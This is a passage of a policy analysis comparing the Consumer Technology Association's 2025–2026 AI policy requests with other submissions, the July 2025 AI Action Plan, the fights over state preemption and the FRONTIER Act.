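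Anthropic supported this with its own finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model at the time, had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. It also reported that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the person asking was openly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 itself was dangerous in this way, but worried that a later, more capable model that answered such questions as readily might be.

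Anthropic would have the government first build its ability to test models, then use the results to decide whether testing should be mandatory. This fills a gap in CTA's comment, which gave no way to find out which models its requirements would cover. But the first stage still depends on developers' cooperation. The government can download and examine an open model like R1 without permission, but it can't fully examine a closed American model unless the developer gives it access.

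TechNet proposed tax credits or grants for companies that took part in voluntary safety tests, and preference in government contracts for those with testing agreements. This would probably persuade more companies to take part, though a developer expecting bad results could still opt out. Google has since moved toward a more formal system. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggests that federal policymakers consider a "frontier AI regulatory organization", but argues against new regulatory regimes that duplicate existing law for less capable AI.

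Center for Democracy & Technology staff worried that a focus on catastrophic risks could draw attention away from harms that were already happening. They wanted NIST's standards to cover discrimination, privacy and systems that don't work, as well as biological and chemical weapons. A test for dangerous knowledge of biology would not reveal that a benefits system wrongly rejects disabled applicants.

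### Copyright

Unlike the developers, CTA proposed letting rights holders opt out of AI training. Google and TechNet supported fair use and exceptions for text and data mining, but neither proposed an opt-out. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that Meta wanted President Trump to declare unilaterally that training on copyrighted data is fair use.

OpenAI argued explicitly against opt-outs. Lehane wrote that the European Union's version made access to data less predictable, which was especially hard on new companies with small budgets. He also argued that Chinese developers would use the material anyway, so an opt-out would hold back American companies while giving creators little protection. He wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese companies had free access to data and American ones lacked fair use.

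The argument about small companies is stronger than the one about China. Checking millions of works for opt-outs costs money, and Google can afford it more easily than a startup can. But under an opt-out, American companies could still use everything that owners haven't withheld. How much they would lose depends on how many owners opt out and how valuable their works are for training, and Lehane estimated neither. Creators would also gain something even if China ignored their wishes, since a novelist who doesn't want OpenAI to train on her books would benefit if OpenAI had to respect that.

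Many creators wanted more than the opt-out CTA had conceded. According to Just Security, the News/Media Alliance, which represents over 2,000 media organizations, complained that developers were using copyrighted material without permission and proposed licensing agreements. Such agreements let owners negotiate payment rather than only refuse the use of their work.

The IAPP reported that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were also worried about copyright infringement in AI training. These people chose to write to the White House, so they are not a representative sample of Americans, but the great majority of the 10,068 submissions raised concerns about a practice that CTA and the developers wanted to protect.

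### Export controls

Nobody in this group proposed giving China free access to advanced American chips. They disagreed about how strict export controls should be and how to treat other countries. Much of the argument was about the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips those in the middle tier could buy.

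Anthropic wanted tighter controls, including:

- a ban on selling China the H20, a chip that is weaker than the leading H100 for initial training but very good at generating text, which developers also need for newer training methods
- agreements to prevent smuggling before high-risk countries could host data centers with more than 50,000 American chips
- a lower limit on orders that middle-tier countries could place without review, which then stood at about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million

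Anthropic did not suggest a new limit for unreviewed orders and said that finding the right one would require analysis of both smuggling and legitimate trade.

OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers but move many more countries into the top one and remove the caps on their computing power. Lehane argued that the United States should get as much of the world as possible to build on American technology, because countries that couldn't buy it might turn to China. Google complained that the rule put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". CTA's position was closer to Google's, because it supported controls on adversaries but put more emphasis on allies, trade and access to foreign data centers.

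Both sides had a plausible case. Loose limits make it easier for a middleman to buy chips and resell them to China, while tight ones may send honest customers to Chinese suppliers. To choose between them, officials would need to know how many chips smugglers were diverting and how good the Chinese alternatives were, but the submissions contained little information on either point. CTA, Google and Anthropic agreed that the Bureau of Industry and Security needed more resources, which would help with enforcement under either approach.

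The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Meta were more concerned about open models, whose weights anyone can download. CDT staff argued that restricting the export of these models would in practice ban their release, since a developer can't post a file on the open internet and keep it inside the United States. They believed this would leave the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. They accepted that future capabilities might justify restrictions, and wanted the government to monitor open models for such capabilities. That caution is sensible, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

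### Workforce

CTA's March comment was unusual in having no workforce proposals. The IAPP found "countless calls" for AI education and training among the organizations' comments.

OpenAI focused on the people who build and maintain data centers as well as those who develop AI. It proposed letting families use 529 plans, which are tax-advantaged education savings accounts, to pay for training as electricians, construction workers, and heating and cooling technicians. It also wanted AI companies to give public universities computing power for research and training. TechNet wanted more science and technology education, starting in early childhood, and a reserve of digital experts who could help federal agencies in emergencies.

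Google asked for AI skills in schools, retraining for workers, and easier immigration for experts in AI, robotics and quantum computing. CTA named the same three fields in its visa proposal that October. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, was more specific. According to Just Security, it wanted the government to add AI jobs with proven shortages to Schedule A, a list of occupations for which employers can hire foreign workers without the usual recruitment and labor certification steps.

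Anthropic proposed no training programs. It wanted the Census Bureau to ask people and businesses how they use AI and for which tasks. Better statistics could show whether the main problem was a shortage of skilled workers, as CTA argued in May, or a shortage of work. Anthropic also wanted the government to study how AI might change the tax base. Most income and payroll tax comes from wages, so a large shift from human work to AI could reduce federal revenue just as more people needed help. OpenAI, TechNet, Google and Anthropic did not propose income support for people who lose their jobs to AI.

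## What the July 2025 plan adopted, and what became of state preemption

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan was 28 pages long, as Andrews noted in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, and consisted mainly of tasks for federal agencies. Its three parts covered innovation, infrastructure and international policy. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), described the plan's goals as "nonbinding".

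CTA got much of what it wanted on deregulation and infrastructure, but it did not get a safe harbor or a federal statute overriding state laws. The table compares its March requests with the plan's three parts, which AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, reproduces in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| CTA's request in March | The plan in July | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Use regulatory sandboxes | Sandboxes with the help of regulators | Adopted |
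| Limit federal AI regulation | Review of rules at every agency | Adopted |
| Measure frontier models' national security capabilities | Evaluations by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Adopted |
| Simplify procedures for infrastructure | Faster environmental permits for data centers | Adopted |
| Enforce export controls with better resources | More monitoring of chip shipments, but no specific budget | Mostly adopted |
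| Stop the spread of burdensome state laws | Limits on AI funding and a review by the communications regulator | Partly adopted |
| Build on NIST's risk framework | Keep it, but remove certain topics | Partly adopted |
| Open large datasets to American businesses | Better scientific data and secure access to some federal data | Partly adopted |
| Oppose foreign restrictions, starting in Europe | Oppose burdensome rules in international bodies | Partly adopted |
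| Preempt state laws by statute | Nothing | Absent |
| Create a safe harbor | Nothing | Absent |
| Establish fair use for training, with an opt-out | Nothing | Absent |
| Exempt businesses in regulated sectors | Nothing | Absent |
| Give federal agencies exclusive authority over automated driving | Nothing | Absent |
| Expand federal power to approve transmission lines | Grid upgrades, but no new siting power | Absent |
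| Keep ENERGY STAR at the Environmental Protection Agency | Nothing | Absent |
| End the leasing of federal land for data centers | Find federal sites for data centers | Contrary |
| Avoid tariffs that raise consumer prices | Secondary tariffs as a tool of export policy | Contrary |

A request missing from the plan could still succeed elsewhere. In September 2025, for example, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced plans to modernize safety standards for automated vehicles, which CTA praised the following month.

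### Testing, trade and federal land

The White House wanted regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to support sandboxes where companies and researchers could test AI tools quickly. Participants would have to share their data and results openly, a condition CTA had not proposed. That might deter a startup whose data is its main asset, but it would let other companies and regulators learn from the tests.

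Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, successor to the AI Safety Institute, would evaluate frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons "in partnership with" their developers. CTA had also accepted narrow requirements for models with dangerous capabilities, but the plan contains none.

The White House was less willing to rely on voluntary compliance in biology. It wanted federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". CTA's safe harbor would have accepted a company's own certificate. The two positions are compatible, because ordering a pathogen's DNA is much more dangerous than most uses of AI, but officials evidently did not consider self-certification enough for every risk.

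CTA had asked the government to align American export controls with those of its allies. The White House instead wanted allies to follow American controls. It was prepared to use secondary tariffs, which penalize a country for its dealings with a third one, against allies that sold what American companies were not allowed to sell. CTA had wanted tariff negotiations to lower trade barriers. Imposing the secondary tariffs would conflict with that goal, but the threat alone would not raise prices if it persuaded allies to cooperate.

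The White House also suggested exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips to catch smuggling. In October, CTA objected to the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require such verification. CTA argued that no workable method existed for AI chips and that smugglers could easily fake GPS signals. It wanted NIST to study feasibility and develop standards first, and it wanted manufacturers to have at least two years to comply.

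The disagreement over federal land is more direct. CTA had called Biden's leasing program unworkable industrial policy, but the plan directed agencies with large landholdings to find sites for data centers and power plants to supply them. CTA may have objected mainly to how Biden's order managed the leases, but it asked for those provisions to be removed and did not suggest a better way to lease the land.

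### Two worker programs

In the plan's section on workers across the economy, the White House told agencies to make AI skills a priority in education and training programs, and told the Treasury to clarify that employers can often reimburse AI training tax-free. It also told the Labor Department to use available funds to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, and to set up a research hub on AI's effects on workers. In another section, on workers who build and maintain AI infrastructure, the White House proposed apprenticeships and other training for jobs such as electrician and heating and cooling technician.

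These sections of the plan and CTA's May comment both cover apprenticeships and AI education. Unlike the comment, the plan also deals with displaced workers, and it omits visas, which CTA raised. The plan is at least as close to what OpenAI wanted on the building trades and what Anthropic wanted on labor statistics as it is to CTA's comment.

Trump had also signed executive orders on AI education and skilled trades in April, a month before CTA sent its workforce proposals.

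### Overlap and influence

CTA welcomed the plan the next day. *CTA Spotlights White House AI Action Plan at Innovation House Event* (2025) describes a public conversation on Capitol Hill between Shapiro and OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, in which Shapiro called the plan "a strong, strategic move". CTA listed less red tape, more energy and infrastructure, and stronger partnerships between government and business as areas where the plan matched its own agenda, but did not list preemption. A White House collection of reactions, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, includes similar praise from Business Roundtable and the technology companies Arm and Box.

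The overlap between the plan and CTA's requests is weak evidence that CTA influenced the plan. Trump's January order had already committed the government to removing barriers to AI, so the plan would probably have favored deregulation whatever CTA wrote. Many commenters also wanted the same things. An early IAPP review of published submissions found that some topics "repeatedly emerged". But popular requests did not always succeed. The law firm Mintz (2025) identified copyright and the preemption of state laws as common themes, and the plan includes neither.

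An unusual CTA request that appeared in the plan would be better evidence of CTA's influence, but the plan omits requests that particularly concerned CTA's members, such as protecting ENERGY STAR. CTA seems to have followed the White House on NIST's framework. It praised the framework in March. The plan then called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and in October CTA asked for a revision "consistent with the AI Action Plan".

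CTA may still have influenced the plan. Lobbyists also talk to officials in private, and a comment can strengthen the position of an official who already agrees with it. A researcher would need earlier drafts of the plan or records of those conversations to trace any influence.

In a September statement praising the plan, CTA (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the administration was "affirming fair use" for AI training and "calling for a moratorium" on state regulation. The plan's three parts contain neither position. CTA may have been referring to other statements by the administration, such as Trump's speech on the day of the plan's release.

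By January 2026, CTA no longer attributed a position on fair use to the administration. It told a House subcommittee that the administration was "reaffirming the use of publicly available data" and calling for an end to the patchwork of state laws (CTA, 2026). But the plan's data proposals concern scientific and government data, and do not settle whether companies may train on a novel or photograph they find online.

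### The moratorium

In March, CTA wanted Congress to replace conflicting state laws with federal law. By May, it also supported the House Energy and Commerce Committee's proposal for a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. Three leaders of CTA's Entrepreneur Council wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson on 20 May to support the moratorium, which CTA (2025) described as a pause while Congress developed a national framework.

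Like TechNet's proposed moratorium, it would begin whether or not Congress ever finished that work, but it would end after ten years. The letter offered CTA's 2023 framework as one possible basis for a national law. In July, CTA wrote in *CTA Focused on Advancing Pro-innovation AI Policy* (2025) that this framework applied to "organizations of all shapes and sizes". CTA was still promoting the framework, although it had left out the framework's general mandate in March.

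On 24 June, Shapiro urged Senate leaders to keep the moratorium in the budget bill. In the letter, CTA (2025) argued that states could still protect people through "technology-neutral" laws against deception, discrimination and safety risks. Under this approach, a state could punish a landlord for rejecting tenants because of their race, whether a person or an AI system made the decision. But the state probably could not require landlords to tell applicants that an AI system had rejected them, because that rule would single out AI.

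Both letters cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a precedent. That law supports CTA's point that Congress can restrain states while a new industry grows. But it restricted only taxes on internet access and discriminatory taxes on online commerce, and left states free to regulate internet businesses in other ways. A ban on enforcing AI-specific laws would restrict states much more.

On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The vote was a clear defeat for CTA on this proposal, but senators who would have accepted a shorter moratorium, or one with national safeguards, could have voted with those who opposed any preemption.

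The action plan appeared three weeks later with a milder approach. The White House did not want AI funding to go to states with "burdensome AI regulations", but promised not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The plan didn't define either category, so a governor could not tell whether signing an AI bill would cost the state money. Agencies could withhold only funds they had discretion over, and only as existing law allowed.

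The White House also told the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfered with the commission's work. The review might matter for AI-generated phone calls, but the commission has little to do with software that screens tenants or job applicants. Andrews nevertheless saw the plan as "another attempt" to stop states from regulating AI. The funding threat could discourage legislators even if it invalidated no laws.

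CTA kept asking for more after the July plan. Its president, Fabrizio, called for a ten-year pause on state AI laws at a House hearing in September, according to an account on longform.social.

One of the plan's first tasks was for OSTP to ask businesses which federal rules hindered AI. In its October response, CTA asked OSTP to support a preemptive federal law and "formally call for a moratorium on state AI laws". A month earlier, CTA had told senators that the administration was already calling for such a moratorium.

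The October comment included other proposals to reduce companies' obligations:

- a federal privacy law that preempts state laws and does not let individuals sue
- liability for AI harms only when they are clearly linked to a party's actions and to foreseeable risks within its control
- the formal end of the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made under Biden

CTA usually preferred voluntary commitments to regulation, but argued that the unclear legal status of these ones created uncertainty.

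### The executive order and the White House framework

In November 2025, Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Washington Legal Foundation [WLF], 2026). On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving BEAD funds for purposes other than building networks. BEAD is a federal program to expand broadband access.

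The order made the plan's general threat about funding more specific, but it couldn't preempt state laws by itself. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that a state law conflicted with an existing federal law or the Constitution. Companies would still have to obey the state law unless a court blocked it.

Shapiro praised the order's national approach, according to *A Single Federal Standard Is Essential for America's AI Leadership*. In January 2026 he signed a coalition letter on federal preemption from the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity (2026). Other signers represented Americans for Tax Reform and CCIA, the technology trade group behind the $600 billion estimate.

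Levy reported in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (2026) that legislators in both parties were not deterred. Connecticut passed a broad AI law that spring. CCIA opposed it at a hearing and then asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto it, but Broadband Breakfast reports that he signed it.

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CTA welcomed them the same day in *One Nation, One Rulebook, CTA Lauds Administration's National AI Framework* (2026), and called for Congress to pass a single standard and the President to sign it. It also agreed that children needed special protection and that harmful deepfakes should be regulated. These concessions were more specific than any in its March 2025 comment, which mentioned neither subject.

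The White House framework also addressed copyright, which the action plan had left out. According to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, the framework said the administration believes that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law, but it left the question to the courts. A draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would instead have declared that training was not fair use. CTA asked Congress not to restrict companies' reliance on fair use. Its statement did not repeat the opt-out for rights holders it had proposed a year earlier.

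### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). CTA responded cautiously in *CTA Welcomes Dedicated Bipartisan Collaboration on AI Policy* (2026), where Fabrizio said the draft "helps advance the conversation" and that avoiding a patchwork was a key goal.

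Critics wanted states to keep the power to go further than federal law. A letter publicized by the Consumer Federation of America (2026) urged Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it".

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Baeza Garcia, in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), described it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the June draft. It applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with a developer's size:

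- Every developer of such a model would publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses and risks, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit.
- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also hire a licensed outside body to assess their safeguards continuously.

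Each violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day. The Commerce Secretary could also temporarily suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, such as helping someone build a weapon that could kill at least 50 people.

The bill is close to CTA's March 2025 position in that its rules target only the most advanced models. But CTA wanted companies to be able to certify their own compliance, while the bill would require outside audits of the larger developers. The summary also includes no general safe harbor for companies that follow NIST's framework.

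The bill's preemption was much narrower than CTA wanted. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. According to Trahan's office, these limits addressed the main concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, which then backed the bill.

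Like the narrower proposals from Google and OpenAI, the bill would do little for the small firms in CTA's argument. Most of the relief would go to what cosponsor Representative Scott Franklin called "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan released a new summary on 19 November that changed even this limited override to floor preemption. A developer might then have to meet a stricter standard in California than elsewhere, the kind of arrangement Shapiro had rejected for privacy law in 2023. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so it was unclear how officials or courts would decide which state laws were protective enough to survive.

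The bill also had little time left. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills expire if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and supporters of the FRONTIER Act would then have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.
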